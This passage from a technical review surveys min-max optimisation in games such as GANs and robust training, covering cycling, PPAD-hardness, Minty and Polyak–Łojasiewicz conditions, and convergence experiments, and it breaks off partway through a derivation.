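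Averaging all past strategies did not solve the problem either, because the average could settle at a non-stationary point. Hsieh and colleagues used examples with two variables and left open whether large games contain similar attractors. They did not conclude that these methods always fail, or that such cycles are the main reason GANs are hard to train.

### A game without a good outcome

Letcher proved that no change of method can guarantee convergence to an acceptable point in every game. A method that follows a different differential equation might still avoid the cycles above, because they are attractors of one particular equation.

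For a single loss, a mild condition is enough to guarantee that a minimum exists. If the loss is continuous and tends to infinity in every direction, a property called coercivity, it has a global minimum. Under further mild conditions, gradient descent with a small enough step converges to a stationary point from any start. Letcher constructed a two-player game in which both losses are coercive but no such minimum exists:

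L₁ = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + xy + g(x, y)
L₂ = y⁶/6 − y²/2 − xy − g(x, y)
g(x, y) = ¼[y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²)].

The first player chooses x to lower L₁, and the second chooses y to lower L₂. Each loss has a part that depends only on that player's own variable. The interaction between the players is zero-sum, because xy + g adds to one loss exactly what it subtracts from the other. The only stationary point is the origin, where both players are at a strict local maximum of their own loss. Near the origin, the field V points away from it in every direction. Letcher calls such a point a strict maximum of the game.

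Letcher calls an algorithm "reasonable" if it meets two requirements. First, it stops only at stationary points. Second, for any strict maximum and any bounded region of starting points, it has settings, such as a small enough step size, for which the starting points in that region that lead to the maximum have measure zero. These requirements are weak because they allow the algorithm to reach points where only one player is at the wrong extreme.

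Any algorithm then has four possible outcomes in this game:

- The strategies grow without bound, and both players' losses tend to infinity.
- The strategies converge to the strict maximum.
- The strategies converge to a point that is not stationary.
- The strategies stay bounded but never converge, which Letcher calls cycling even if the path is not periodic.

A reasonable algorithm can avoid converging to the strict maximum or to a non-stationary point only by diverging or cycling. Letcher ran GDA, EG, OMD and other methods in 1,000 experiments with a step size of 0.01, and every run cycled.

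The theorem also explains why convergence proofs for a single loss do not apply to games. These proofs rely on a measure of progress, a quantity that falls at every step until the algorithm comes to rest. For gradient descent on one function, this quantity is the loss itself. Letcher proved that no continuous measure of progress exists for a reasonable algorithm whose iterates stay bounded in this game. Such a measure would force the iterates towards a resting point, and the only candidate is the strict maximum.

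### A good point with a tiny basin

One might blame the failure on the lack of any acceptable stationary point. Letcher therefore modified the game inside a small disc around the origin so that each player's own curvature there changes from −1 to +1. The origin becomes a strict local Nash equilibrium and remains the only stationary point. Outside the disc the players' gradients are the same as before. (The modified losses have a kink at the edge of the disc.)

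Letcher proved that, for any reasonable algorithm and any bounded, continuous distribution of starting points, a small enough disc makes the algorithm cycle or diverge with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Thus, knowing that an equilibrium exists, or even that it attracts all nearby play, does not tell us how large its basin is.

A third theorem concerns the zero-sum game

f(x, y) = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4.

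Its only stationary point is again the origin, where the minimiser is at a local maximum of its loss and the maximiser at a local minimum of its payoff. Letcher proved that GDA, EG, OMD and several other methods, including consensus optimisation and competitive gradient descent, almost surely stay bounded without converging when their steps are small. The differential equation shows why. With s = x² + y²,

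ds/dt = 2(s − x⁴ − y⁴),

and x⁴ + y⁴ always lies between s²/2 and s². The squared distance s therefore grows whenever it is below 1 and shrinks whenever it is above 2. Play is trapped in a ring that contains no stationary point.

Unlike in the almost bilinear game, a larger constant step does not make the origin attract EG here. The eigenvalues are 1 ± i, so the squared modulus of EG's multiplier is 1 + 2a + 2a² + 4a³ + 4a⁴, which exceeds 1 at every step size a.

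The zero-sum result is narrower than the theorem on reasonable algorithms because it covers only a list of existing methods. Letcher's coercive construction does not apply to zero-sum games, since two opposed losses cannot both tend to infinity. Letcher left open whether some reasonable algorithm could have a global guarantee for zero-sum games.

Letcher also noted that games like these may not arise in practice. In large games such as GANs, good local solutions may have basins wide enough to prevent cycling, but nobody had proved or disproved this. Letcher suggested that cycles may be better than the alternative, and in some settings may even count as solutions. They would be less acceptable if they made a self-driving car's predictions oscillate.

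### Why global optima are out of reach in general

Cycling is a property of particular update rules, while complexity theory studies how much work any method must do to find a solution. Finding a global solution can be computationally hard even when only one player is active.

Suppose a minimiser chooses a point in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, divided into 10ᵈ cells with sides of length 0.1. The loss is flat except for a smooth dip inside one cell, and the method has no information about which cell. If the slope changes by at most L times the distance moved, the dip can be about 0.0006L deep in any number of dimensions.

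A query to any other cell returns the same value and a zero gradient, so it only rules out that cell. If the dip's location is random, a method must query about half the cells to find it with probability one half, which in 20 dimensions means 5 × 10¹⁹ queries. GDA, EG and OGDA stop immediately at almost any starting point because the gradient there is zero, so restarting them at random points amounts to guessing cells.

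Minimising this loss is a zero-sum game in which the maximiser's choice has no effect, so the same bound applies to finding a global equilibrium.

Stationary points of a single loss are much easier to find. With step size 1/L, a gradient step from a point where the gradient has length at least η lowers the loss by at least η²/(2L). If the loss can fall by at most B in total, gradient descent must find a gradient shorter than η within 2LB/η² steps. This bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, but the argument relies on the loss falling at every step, and a game may have no quantity that does so.

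### Approximate local solutions under coupled constraints

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, studied how hard it is to find a point where neither player can gain η or more by moving a distance of at most δ. The difficulty depends on how δ compares with η. Suppose that f has slope at most 1, that its slope changes by at most the distance moved, and that η = 0.005:

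- If δ is below 0.005, every point qualifies, because no move that short can change f by 0.005.
- If δ is below 0.1, a solution exists on every closed, bounded and convex feasible set. Finding one is computationally equivalent to finding an approximate resting point of GDA with projection onto that set.
- If δ is comparable to the size of the whole set, there may be no solution, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

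In the game (x − y)², one player chooses x to minimise the function and the other chooses y to maximise it, both between 0 and 1. The game has no global equilibrium, because the minimiser wants to match the maximiser's number and the maximiser wants a different one. Every point where x = y is still stationary, because both gradients are zero there.

For the middle range of δ, Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the problem is PPAD-complete when the constraints are coupled, meaning that one player's choice can restrict the other's options. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. The standard example is a network of directed lines and loops, in which a short program computes the next and previous nodes for any given node. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end. One must exist, but the network can have 2ⁿ nodes for an input of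 length n, so following the line may take exponentially many steps.

A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in this class. An algorithm that always found approximate local min-max points in polynomial time could therefore also be used to solve the network problem and find approximate Nash equilibria in all finite games in polynomial time, but no such algorithm is known.

Daskalakis and colleagues also proved a bound that needs no assumption about PPAD. A method that can only query the values and gradients of f needs, in the worst case, a number of queries that is exponential in the number of dimensions, in 1/η or in one of the bounds on the slope of f.

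They illustrated the difference from minimisation with long paths on which the players take turns improving their own results. If both players want to lower the same function, every move lowers its value, so the value measures progress along the path, and the path can never return to its start. If one player lowers f by 1 and the other then raises it by 1, the value is back where it was, so it doesn't measure progress and the path can form a loop.

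The proof relied heavily on the coupled constraints. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, explained that earlier hardness proofs build games of the form f(x, y) = F(x)·(x − y), where F is a vector field that encodes a hard problem, and use a coupled constraint to keep x close to y. The gradient in y is −F(x), and the gradient in x is F(x) plus a term that is small when x and y are close. The minimiser and the maximiser then move in the same direction, −F(x), and can stop only at a solution of the hard problem. Without the constraint, the extra term can be large and the argument fails.

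*Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that coupled constraints make the problem PPAD-hard even for a bilinear f if the two players have different constraints. The 2020 result therefore left open whether the nonconvexity of f alone makes the problem hard. A GAN has no coupled constraints, since the generator's weights do not restrict which weights the discriminator may use.

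### Separate constraints and symmetric play

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) gave a partial answer for symmetric games in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*. In these games, both players have the same strategy set, and swapping their strategies swaps their results, so f(x, y) = −f(y, x). Such a game always has a symmetric stationary point, where x = y. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding one approximately is PPAD-complete, even when f is quadratic.

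This limits any method in which both players follow the same rule, including simultaneous gradient descent, EG and OGDA. If the players start from the same strategy, the symmetry gives them identical updates, so x and y stay equal and play can converge only to a symmetric point. From such a start, none of these methods can reliably reach an approximate stationary point of these games in polynomial time unless every PPAD problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

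Finding an asymmetric stationary point instead is no easier. One may not exist, and Anagnostides and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish games that have a clearly asymmetric approximate stationary point from games in which every approximate stationary point is nearly symmetric. Their results did not rule out an efficient method for finding a stationary point that may be either symmetric or asymmetric.

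Bernasconi and Castiglioni settled that question in February 2026 by proving that finding an approximate stationary point is PPAD-hard even when each player independently chooses any point in a cube. The obstacle was that, in a zero-sum game, rewarding one player for imitating the other also rewards the other for avoiding imitation.

The construction uses this conflict to represent a logical circuit. Each wire in the circuit has a small game between the two players, and it carries a one if the players' variables for that wire are far apart and a zero if they are close together. The payoffs push the variables apart or together according to the output each gate should have.

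The players may stay together where the circuit requires them to separate. Bernasconi and Castiglioni could not prevent this, so they designed the payoffs so that, when it happens, the players' common position solves a second PPAD-hard problem. Every approximate stationary point therefore gives a solution to one of the two hard problems.

Finding the resting points of gradient descent on a single function belongs to CLS, a class of problems in which some quantity improves as the search proceeds, whereas finding those of gradient descent-ascent (GDA) is a pure fixed-point problem with no such quantity.

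Three months later, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, proved the matching bound on queries. When players choose independently from cubes, any method that uses only values and gradients, including GDA, EG and OGDA, needs a number of queries exponential in the dimension d, even if the required accuracy η shrinks only as fast as a power of 1/d. The bound holds whether or not PPAD problems are hard, even with unlimited computation between queries. Because every local Nash equilibrium is a stationary point, the bound also applies to methods that promise to find an approximate local Nash equilibrium whenever one exists, but only if the hard games have one. The theorem does not guarantee that they do.

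The exponential bound requires a loss that is nonconvex for the minimiser and nonconcave for the maximiser. If f is concave in y and the constraints are separate, known methods need only polynomially many queries. *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Pan, Zheng and Li, 2026) gives the best possible rates for deterministic methods. Finding a point that is approximately stationary for both players takes on the order of 1/η^(5/2) queries, and finding an x that is approximately stationary for the worst-case loss, max over y of f(x, y), takes on the order of 1/η³. Making η ten times smaller therefore requires about 316 times as many queries for the first target and 1,000 times as many for the second.

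### What worst-case bounds mean for typical games

A lower bound of this kind proves that for every method there is a game on which it fails, but not how common such games are. The hard games encode circuits and fixed-point problems in many dimensions, and the proofs give no reason to think that a GAN or a robust classifier has this structure.

Finding a global minimum is also exponentially hard in the worst case, yet gradient descent trains large neural networks well. Daskalakis, in *Game Theory & Machine Learning*, attributed this to the empirical finding that local minima are good enough. He reported that training competing networks goes much worse and is often cyclic or chaotic. Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggested that computational hardness is a fundamental reason for these difficulties. They may be right, but the proofs do not establish this, because cycling also occurs in computationally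 easy games. In the almost bilinear game with two variables, a search over a fine grid finds the stationary point quickly, while GDA with small steps circles it forever.

The bounds concern the time needed to find any approximate stationary point, including those where a player is at the wrong extreme. A method that stops quickly at such a point has solved the problem in these theorems without finding an equilibrium. The bounds also do not show that any of the three methods is better than the others, or predict where each will end up from a given start.

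For Daskalakis, the way forward was to identify structural properties that make games tractable, since no method can be efficient on all of them.

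## From 2018: conditions that guarantee convergence from any start

The hardness theorems apply to losses without special structure. Researchers have proved that, under extra assumptions about the loss, extragradient (EG), OGDA or an alternating version of GDA approaches a stationary point from any start. Most of these theorems guarantee only stationarity, and some games that meet their assumptions have stationary points that are not equilibria. A stronger assumption, the two-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, makes every stationary point a global Nash equilibrium.

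### Minty solutions and coherence

An early condition of this kind came from Mertikopoulos and colleagues in 2018, for EG with a mirror map. It concerns Minty solutions. A joint strategy z* is a Minty solution if

V(z)·(z − z*) ≤ 0 for every feasible z.

The field V then never points away from z* at any point z. The condition for a stationary point uses V(z*) instead of V(z), so it restricts the field only at z*.

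In a zero-sum game, every Minty solution is a global Nash equilibrium. If the maximiser stays at y* and the minimiser moves away from x* along any straight line, the Minty condition implies that the loss never falls, so no point on the line is better for the minimiser than x*. The same argument applies to the maximiser.

The converse is false. In the game 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² − y², the global equilibrium is (2, 0). As the minimiser moves left from x = 2, the loss rises until x = 0 and then falls until x = −1. Because the loss falls while x is moving away from 2, (2, 0) is not a Minty solution.

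Every equilibrium of a convex-concave game is a Minty solution, and some other games have one too. Mertikopoulos and colleagues give the example

f(x, y) = (x⁴y² + x² + 1)(x²y⁴ − y² + 1),

with x and y between −1 and 1. At x = 1 the maximiser's payoff is 2 at y = 0, falls to about 1.81 at y = ±0.58 and rises to 3 at y = ±1, so it is far from concave. Yet the field never points away from (0, 0), the game's only global equilibrium.

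Mertikopoulos and colleagues called a zero-sum game coherent if its global equilibria are exactly its Minty solutions. The game is strictly coherent if the Minty inequality is also strict at every z that is not an equilibrium. It is null-coherent if the two sides of the inequality are equal everywhere, as in the game xy.

### Why an EG step moves no farther from a Minty solution

Let w = z + aV(z) be the trial point and z′ = z + aV(w) the next iterate. Expanding the square gives

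‖z′ − z*‖² = ‖z − z*‖² + 2aV(w)·(z − z*) + a²‖V(w)‖².

Substituting z = w − aV(z) in the middle term turns the right-hand side into

‖z − z*‖² + 2aV(w)·(w − z*) + a²‖V(w) − V(z)‖² − a²‖V(z)‖².

If z* is a Minty solution, the second term is zero or negative. If the field changes by at most L times the distance moved, the third term is at most a⁴L²‖V(z)‖², because the trial step has length a‖V(z)‖. Therefore

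‖z′ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − a²(1 − a²L²)‖V(z)‖².

If aL < 1, every step brings play closer to z* unless V(z) is zero. The same argument works for a mirror map, with the Bregman divergence in place of the squared distance.

After one GDA step of size a, the squared distance to an equilibrium z* is ‖z − z*‖² + 2aV(z)·(z − z*) + a²‖V(z)‖². The last term increases the distance, and in a null-coherent game the middle term is zero, so nothing offsets the increase. In strictly coherent games the middle term is negative away from the equilibria, and Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that mirror descent, the mirror-map version of GDA, converges there if its steps shrink at a suitable rate.

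The inequality for EG also limits how many steps it needs. The squared distance to z* starts at D² and cannot fall below zero, so the reductions add up to at most D². With a = 1/(√2 L), at least one of the first T iterates therefore satisfies ‖V(z)‖ ≤ 2LD/√T. If L and D are both 1, EG finds a point where the field's length is at most 0.01 within 40,000 steps, in any number of dimensions. The exponential lower bounds do not apply because the hard games have no such z*. Song, Zhou and colleagues obtained the same dependence on accuracy for a related method that computes one gradient per step, in *Optimistic Dual Extrapolation for Coherent Non-monotone Variational Inequalities* (2020).

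*On the modes of convergence of Stochastic Optimistic Mirror Descent* (Ma, Aeron and Mansour, 2019) corrected two of the claims Mertikopoulos and colleagues made in 2018. The first was that the distance to the eventual limit shrinks at every step. Ma and colleagues could prove this only after some number of steps, unless the limit satisfies the Minty condition everywhere. The second was convergence with probability 1 for noisy gradients in strictly coherent games. Ma and colleagues found details missing from the proof and established convergence only with a probability that can be as close to 1 as desired, given small enough steps.

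Mertikopoulos and colleagues also trained GANs on a mixture of 16 normal distributions arranged in a four-by-four grid. Over at least 20,000 iterations, the standard optimisers Adam and RMSprop oscillated or suffered mode collapse. Adding an extragradient step greatly reduced the oscillation, and the generators learned the mixture better. The experiments did not test whether the GAN losses were coherent, so they are stronger evidence for the method than for the coherence condition.

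### The weak Minty condition

Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan relaxed the requirement in *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization* (2020). A weak Minty solution z* satisfies

V(z)·(z − z*) ≤ ρ‖V(z)‖² for every z,

where ρ ≥ 0 is a constant. The field may now point away from z*, but only to a degree that its own length limits. Setting ρ = 0 gives back the Minty condition. (Some papers write ρ/2 in place of ρ, so their constants differ by a factor of two.)

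EG now needs a trial step a that is longer than its final step b. The same expansion as before gives

‖z′ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − b(a − 2ρ − b)‖V(w)‖² − ab(1 − a²L²)‖V(z)‖².

The distance shrinks if a < 1/L and b < a − 2ρ. Both conditions can hold only if ρ < 1/(2L), and as ρ approaches that limit, the final step size b must shrink to zero. Diakonikolas and colleagues set b to half the trial step size a, so the second condition becomes ρ < a/4.

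Pethick, Latafat and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping limit cycles*, widened the range of ρ for which convergence was known, allowed constraints and let the step size adapt during the run. Böhm (2022), in *Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions*, asked whether OGDA could match the guarantees of EG. *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization* (2025) proved that past extragradient, the form of EG that reuses a stored gradient, converges for every ρ < 1/(2L). The earlier limit was 3/(8L), and the new one cannot be improved even with exact gradients. The trial step a must lie between the larger of 2ρ and 1/(2L) and 1/L, and the final step must be smaller than both a − 2ρ and (1/L − a)/4.

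These results need one constant L for the whole space, which most polynomial losses do not have. *Extragradient Method for (L₀, L₁)-Lipschitz Root-finding Problems* (2025) lets the field change faster where its norm is larger, and a second constant, L₁, controls how much faster. Its guarantee for weak Minty solutions holds only from starts close enough to the solution. The largest ρ it allows is proportional to 1/(1 + L₁D exp(L₁D)), where D is the starting distance. With L₁ = 1 and D = 3, this expression is about 1/61.

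Unlike a Minty solution, a weak Minty solution need not be an equilibrium. In the game f₂ = x²/2 + y²/2 + 4xy, the maximiser is at a local minimum of its payoff at the origin. The field there satisfies

V(z)·z = y² − x² and ‖V(z)‖² = 17x² + 16xy + 17y²,

and ‖V(z)‖²/15 exceeds V(z)·z by 2(4x + y)²/15, which is never negative. The origin is therefore a weak Minty solution with ρ = 1/15. Since L = 5, this is below the limit of 1/10. With a = 0.18 and b = 0.04, EG converges to the origin from every point in the plane, at a rate of about 0.905 per step, although the maximiser could gain there by moving in either direction.

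The same thing happens in the almost bilinear game, xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), where small-step methods end on a cycle. Here V(z)·z = ε(y² − y⁴) ≤ εy² ≤ ε‖V(z)‖², so the origin is a weak Minty solution with ρ = ε. For small ε, and within a bounded region so that L is finite, a trial step longer than 2ε with a short enough final step makes play leave the cycle and converge to the origin. Pethick and colleagues gave other examples in which many existing methods provably converge to limit cycles but their method converges globally. Escaping a cycle is useful only if the stationary point the method then reaches is a solution, and the weak Minty condition does not guarantee that.

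### A Minty solution can coexist with a wrong stopping point

Even the original Minty condition, with ρ = 0, does not guarantee that EG reaches the Minty solution. Consider a single player who minimises

F(x) = x⁴/4 − 2x³/3 + x²/2, with derivative F′(x) = x(x − 1)².

The derivative is negative below 0 and never negative above it, so x = 0 is the global minimum. It is also a Minty solution, because F′(x)·x = x²(x − 1)² is never negative. But the derivative is also zero at x = 1, which is not a local minimum because F decreases as x moves from 1 towards 0.

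Gradient descent from x = 2 moves left, and the slope shrinks like (x − 1)² as x approaches 1. With a = 0.05, x is about 1.02 after 1,000 steps and never crosses 1. EG and OGDA behave the same way. This is consistent with the inequality for EG, because the distance to the Minty solution still falls at every step, from 2 towards 1, but by smaller amounts as the slope shrinks. The avoidance theorem does not apply, because the second derivative of F is zero at x = 1, so the point is not linearly unstable. Every start slightly above 1 converges to it, so a random start can end there with positive probability.

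This loss is coherent by the 2018 preprint's definition, since its only global minimum is its only Minty solution. The preprint's convergence theorem is therefore false as stated. The proof shows that the limit is stationary and then treats it as a Minty solution. The published version's definition, as quoted by Ma and colleagues, adds the assumption that every stationary point solves the game, which excludes this loss.

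Strict coherence also rules them out. At a stationary point the field cannot point towards any other feasible point, whereas strict coherence requires it to point at least partly towards the equilibrium from everywhere else. The loss F fails this test at x = 1, where F′(x)·x is zero. Song and colleagues used a stronger version with a constant σ > 0,

V(z)·(z − z*) ≤ −σ‖z − z*‖²,

under which z* is the only stationary point. It also improves the speed: their method's error now shrinks by a constant factor per step, so each extra digit of accuracy costs a fixed number of steps.

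Stationary points that are not global equilibria do not always prevent convergence to one. Song and colleagues give the game x²y², in which the origin is the only Minty solution but every point on either axis is stationary. The points with x = 0 are global equilibria, but the other stationary points are not, because the maximiser could raise x²y² by changing y from 0. Near those other points, the maximiser's steps move y away from 0, so with small steps almost every start leads to an equilibrium with x = 0.

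### Nonconvex losses with a strongly concave maximiser

Other work requires only smoothness in x, the minimiser's variable, but assumes that f is strongly concave in y, meaning that f curves downwards in y at a rate of at least some m > 0 for every x. The maximiser then has exactly one best reply to each x, and the worst-case loss φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y) has a gradient everywhere. Training a robust classifier satisfies this assumption if the attacker's objective penalises large changes to the input heavily enough.

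Mahdavinia, Deng and colleagues (2022) proved in *Tight Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods For Nonconvex Minimax Problems* that EG and OGDA find an x with ‖∇φ(x)‖ ≤ η in order κ²/η² gradient evaluations, where κ = L/m. Making η ten times smaller multiplies this number by 100, and doubling κ multiplies it by four. With noisy gradients, the number rises to order κ³/η⁴.

The theorem relies on timescale separation. For EG, the maximiser's step size is 1/(4L) and the minimiser's is at most 1/(75κ²L). If κ = 10, the maximiser's step size is at least 1,875 times as large, so y stays near its best response while x slowly descends φ.

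GDA with separated steps also needs order κ²/η² evaluations, so looking ahead does not improve the order of the bound. Mahdavinia and colleagues showed that their analysis of EG and OGDA is tight, because with these step sizes both methods need that many evaluations on some games. For any choice of step sizes, all three methods need at least order κ/η² evaluations on some games.

If f is concave in y but not strongly concave, φ can have kinks, so the theorem instead bounds the gradient of a smoothed version of φ. The maximiser's choices must also lie in a bounded set. EG and OGDA then need on the order of 1/η⁶ evaluations, so ten times the accuracy takes a million times as many. More elaborate methods need only on the order of 1/η³.

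These theorems guarantee more for the maximiser than for the minimiser. When y is the best reply to x, the maximiser cannot gain by any move, however large. For the minimiser, the theorems promise only that φ is nearly flat. In the game 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² − y², which is strongly concave in y, a method that stops in the shallow valley at x = −1 has met the target, although a jump to x = 2 would lower the worst-case loss by 27. (The theorem itself also requires the slope of f to change at a bounded rate, but altering this loss far from the origin would meet that requirement and leave both points in place.)

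### The two-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

To exclude such points, a condition has to connect the slope at a point with how much a player could gain by a large move. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition does this for a single function F with minimum value F*:

‖∇F(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(F(x) − F*) for every x,

where μ > 0. A small slope is then possible only where F is close to its global minimum. The function need not be convex. For example, x² + 3 sin²x meets the condition although it curves downwards around x = π/2, because its slope is zero only at the global minimum, x = 0. The loss with derivative x(x − 1)² fails it, because at x = 1 the slope is zero but the loss is 1/12 above its minimum.

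The two-sided version applies the condition to each player's problem with the opponent held fixed:

‖∂f/∂x‖² ≥ 2μ₁[f(x, y) − min over x′ of f(x′, y)]
‖∂f/∂y‖² ≥ 2μ₂[max over y′ of f(x, y′) − f(x, y)].

Each bracket contains the most that one player could gain by changing its own strategy. At a stationary point both left-hand sides are zero, so neither player can gain and the point is a global Nash equilibrium. The result also holds approximately, since a minimiser whose gradient has length η can gain at most η²/(2μ₁). The condition does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists, so the convergence theorems assume that one does.

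A theorem by Yang, Kiyavash and He, which Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis build on, shows that alternating GDA converges under this condition. In alternating GDA, the minimiser steps first and the maximiser then computes its gradient at the minimiser's new position. The proof tracks the quantity

P = [φ(x) − φ*] + λ[φ(x) − f(x, y)],

where φ* is the lowest possible worst-case loss and λ is a positive weight. The first bracket measures how far x is from solving the sequential game, and the second measures how much the maximiser could still gain. With a maximiser step of 1/L and a minimiser step of μ₂²/(18L³), P has a bound that shrinks by a constant factor per step. No such measure of progress exists for games in general, as Letcher proved.

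Simultaneous GDA can diverge in this class, as it does in the game x²/20 − y²/20 + 4xy unless its steps are very small.

If only the maximiser's side satisfies the PL condition, convergence is again guaranteed only to stationary points of φ. Lu and Wang (2025), in *A first-order method for constrained nonconvex-nonconcave minimax optimization*, weakened this one-sided condition to a Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition, which allows other powers of the gap, and required it only where the maximiser's payoff is close enough to its maximum.

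One of their examples has payoff −x² sin y, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 2π/3. At y = π/2 the slope in y is zero, but the payoff is the worst possible for the player choosing y, so the condition does not hold on the full interval. It does hold if y is restricted to values between 0 and π/6, near the best reply y = 0. Lu and Wang's method, which they revised in May 2026, is still designed to find only an approximate stationary point of the worst-case loss.

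### Wide networks that reach a global equilibrium

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis showed that neural networks satisfy the two-sided condition in hidden convex-concave games, where the payoff is convex-concave in the networks' outputs but not in their weights. In these games, a bad start can lead to a false equilibrium.

Let J be the Jacobian of one player's outputs with respect to its weights, with the outputs for all n training samples stacked into one vector, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is JᵀG. Its length is at least s‖G‖, where s is the smallest singular value of J. If the loss is strongly convex in the outputs with constant μ, then ‖G‖² is at least 2μ times the player's largest possible gain. The squared length of the weight gradient is therefore at least 2μs² times that gain, which is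 the PL condition with constant μs².

When s is positive, small changes to a player's weights can move its outputs in any direction. At a false equilibrium, s is zero. When a player is at a local maximum of its output function, no small change to its weights raises the output. The guarantee therefore requires s to stay away from zero throughout training.

If a two-layer network's initial weights are drawn from suitable normal distributions, s starts out large with high probability, and its lower bound grows in proportion to the square root of the number of hidden units. s could fall as the weights move during training, but if J changes by at most β per unit of distance the weights move, s stays at or above half its initial value within a ball of radius R = s/(2β) around the starting weights.

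It remains to show that play never leaves the ball. Under the two-sided condition, the combined length of both players' moves at step t is at most √α · c^(t/2) · √P₀, where P₀ is the initial value of P and α and c < 1 are constants. Adding up these lengths bounds the whole path by

√α · √P₀ / (1 − √c).

If this is less than R, play stays where the condition holds and so converges to a global equilibrium. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis bound P₀ by the size of the initial gradients, and small initial weights keep those gradients small. They note that a small P₀ also means the players begin fairly close to equilibrium.

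To meet the requirement on P₀, each network must have on the order of μ²n³/d hidden units, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training samples and d is the number of input variables per sample. Comparable results for training one network require a width of only order n. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so n³/d is about 2.8 × 10¹¹ hidden units per network, before the factor μ² and any constants. The theorem therefore shows that global convergence is possible for such games, but it does not explain how networks of ordinary size behave.

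With that width, alternating GDA brings the Nash gap below any chosen level with high probability, and the number of steps grows only logarithmically as that level shrinks. The Nash gap is the sum of the most each player could gain by changing strategy alone.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also studied games in which each player chooses the input to a neural network with fixed random weights, as an attacker does when searching for an image that fools a classifier. The payoff is bilinear in the networks' outputs, plus a small penalty (ε/2)‖F‖² on the minimiser's outputs F and a matching one on the maximiser's. Flokas and colleagues had shown that GDA can get stuck at a false equilibrium in such games if the networks are badly chosen. But if the networks have random weights and enough hidden units, alternating GDA reaches an approximate equilibrium with high probability, in on the order of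 (1/ε) log(1/ε) steps.

The theorem for trained weights covers only networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, which excludes the common ReLU, max(0, x). The loss must also be separable, meaning that it is a strongly convex function of the minimiser's outputs, minus a strongly convex function of the maximiser's, plus a bilinear term that couples them. A purely bilinear hidden game such as Matching Pennies meets this condition only with added penalties like those above, which can move its equilibrium.

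In practice, networks are usually much deeper, and one player often takes several training steps for each step of the other. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved their result only for alternating GDA, and a version for EG or OMD would need its own bound on path length.

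## From 2023: experiments that map starting points to outcomes, and a method aimed at the global equilibrium

The conditions that guarantee convergence are often impossible to check in practice. Researchers can instead run each method from several starting points and record where it ends. Chen and colleagues did this for a small robust-training game. Gradient methods reached the global equilibrium from some starting points and a different stationary point from others. They also proposed a method that transforms the game so that a simple check can prove a solution is a global equilibrium.

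### Six starts in a robust-training game

One player trains a two-layer network by choosing a single parameter x₁, and the other perturbs the training data by an amount x₂. The first player minimises, and the second maximises,

ℓ + (λ₁/2)x₁² − (λ₂/2)x₂²,

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of classification error, and the other two terms penalise large choices. The game has a global equilibrium at (1.63, 0.86) and another stationary point at (−1.69, 1.90).

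Chen and colleagues ran gradient descent, OMD, EG and their own algorithm from six starts. Their algorithm reached the global equilibrium every time. For four of the starts, they also describe where the other three methods ended:

| Start | Distance to the global equilibrium | Distance to the other stationary point | Where gradient descent, OMD and EG ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2.5) | 3.4 | 5.7 | Global equilibrium |
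| (3.5, 4.25) | 3.9 | 5.7 | Global equilibrium |
| (−4, −4) | 7.4 | 6.3 | Other stationary point |
| (0, −3) | 4.2 | 5.2 | Other stationary point |

The start (0, −3) is closer to the global equilibrium than to the point where the three methods stopped, so distance alone does not predict the outcome. The remaining starts, (−1.5, 3.5) and (−4, −0.5), are closer to the other stationary point. For these, the text describes only the new algorithm's result, and the other methods' paths appear only in a plot.

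Looking ahead made no difference in the four runs, whereas GDA and OGDA had very different success rates in the 2018 experiment with 10,000 starting points. Four runs are too few to show that the three methods have the same basins here. Chen and colleagues do not report each player's curvature at (−1.69, 1.90), so it is unclear whether that point is a local Nash equilibrium.

The runs stopped when two successive iterates differed by at most 0.001. This rule is weak when step sizes shrink. With the step size 2/(k + 1) that Chen and colleagues used for their own algorithm, an ordinary gradient step at k = 1,999 meets the rule wherever the field has length 1 or less. A separate check is therefore needed to show that a run has found an equilibrium.

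### Transforming the game

The new algorithm is also a form of simultaneous gradient descent with a mirror map, but Chen and colleagues apply it to a transformed game with additional variables.

A single player is enough to show the steps. Suppose a sensor on a line must find its own position x. A neighbour sits at 0, the measured squared distance to it is 4, and a separate estimate puts the sensor at 2. A natural loss is

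F(x) = (x² − 4)² + (x − 2)².

It has its global minimum, 0, at x = 2 and a local minimum of about 14.9 at x = −1.71. Gradient descent with small steps ends at the local minimum from moderate starting points left of −0.29.

1. **Write the loss as a convex function of quadratics.** With q = x² − 4, the first term is q², which is convex in q although it is not convex in x. The second term is already convex in x and can stay as it is.

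2. **Introduce a conjugate variable.** A convex function is the highest of its tangent lines, so q² is the maximum over σ of σq − σ²/4, and the maximum occurs at σ = 2q. Dropping the maximum gives a function of two variables,
Γ(x, σ) = σ(x² − 4) − σ²/4 + (x − 2)².
For a fixed σ, this function is quadratic in x.

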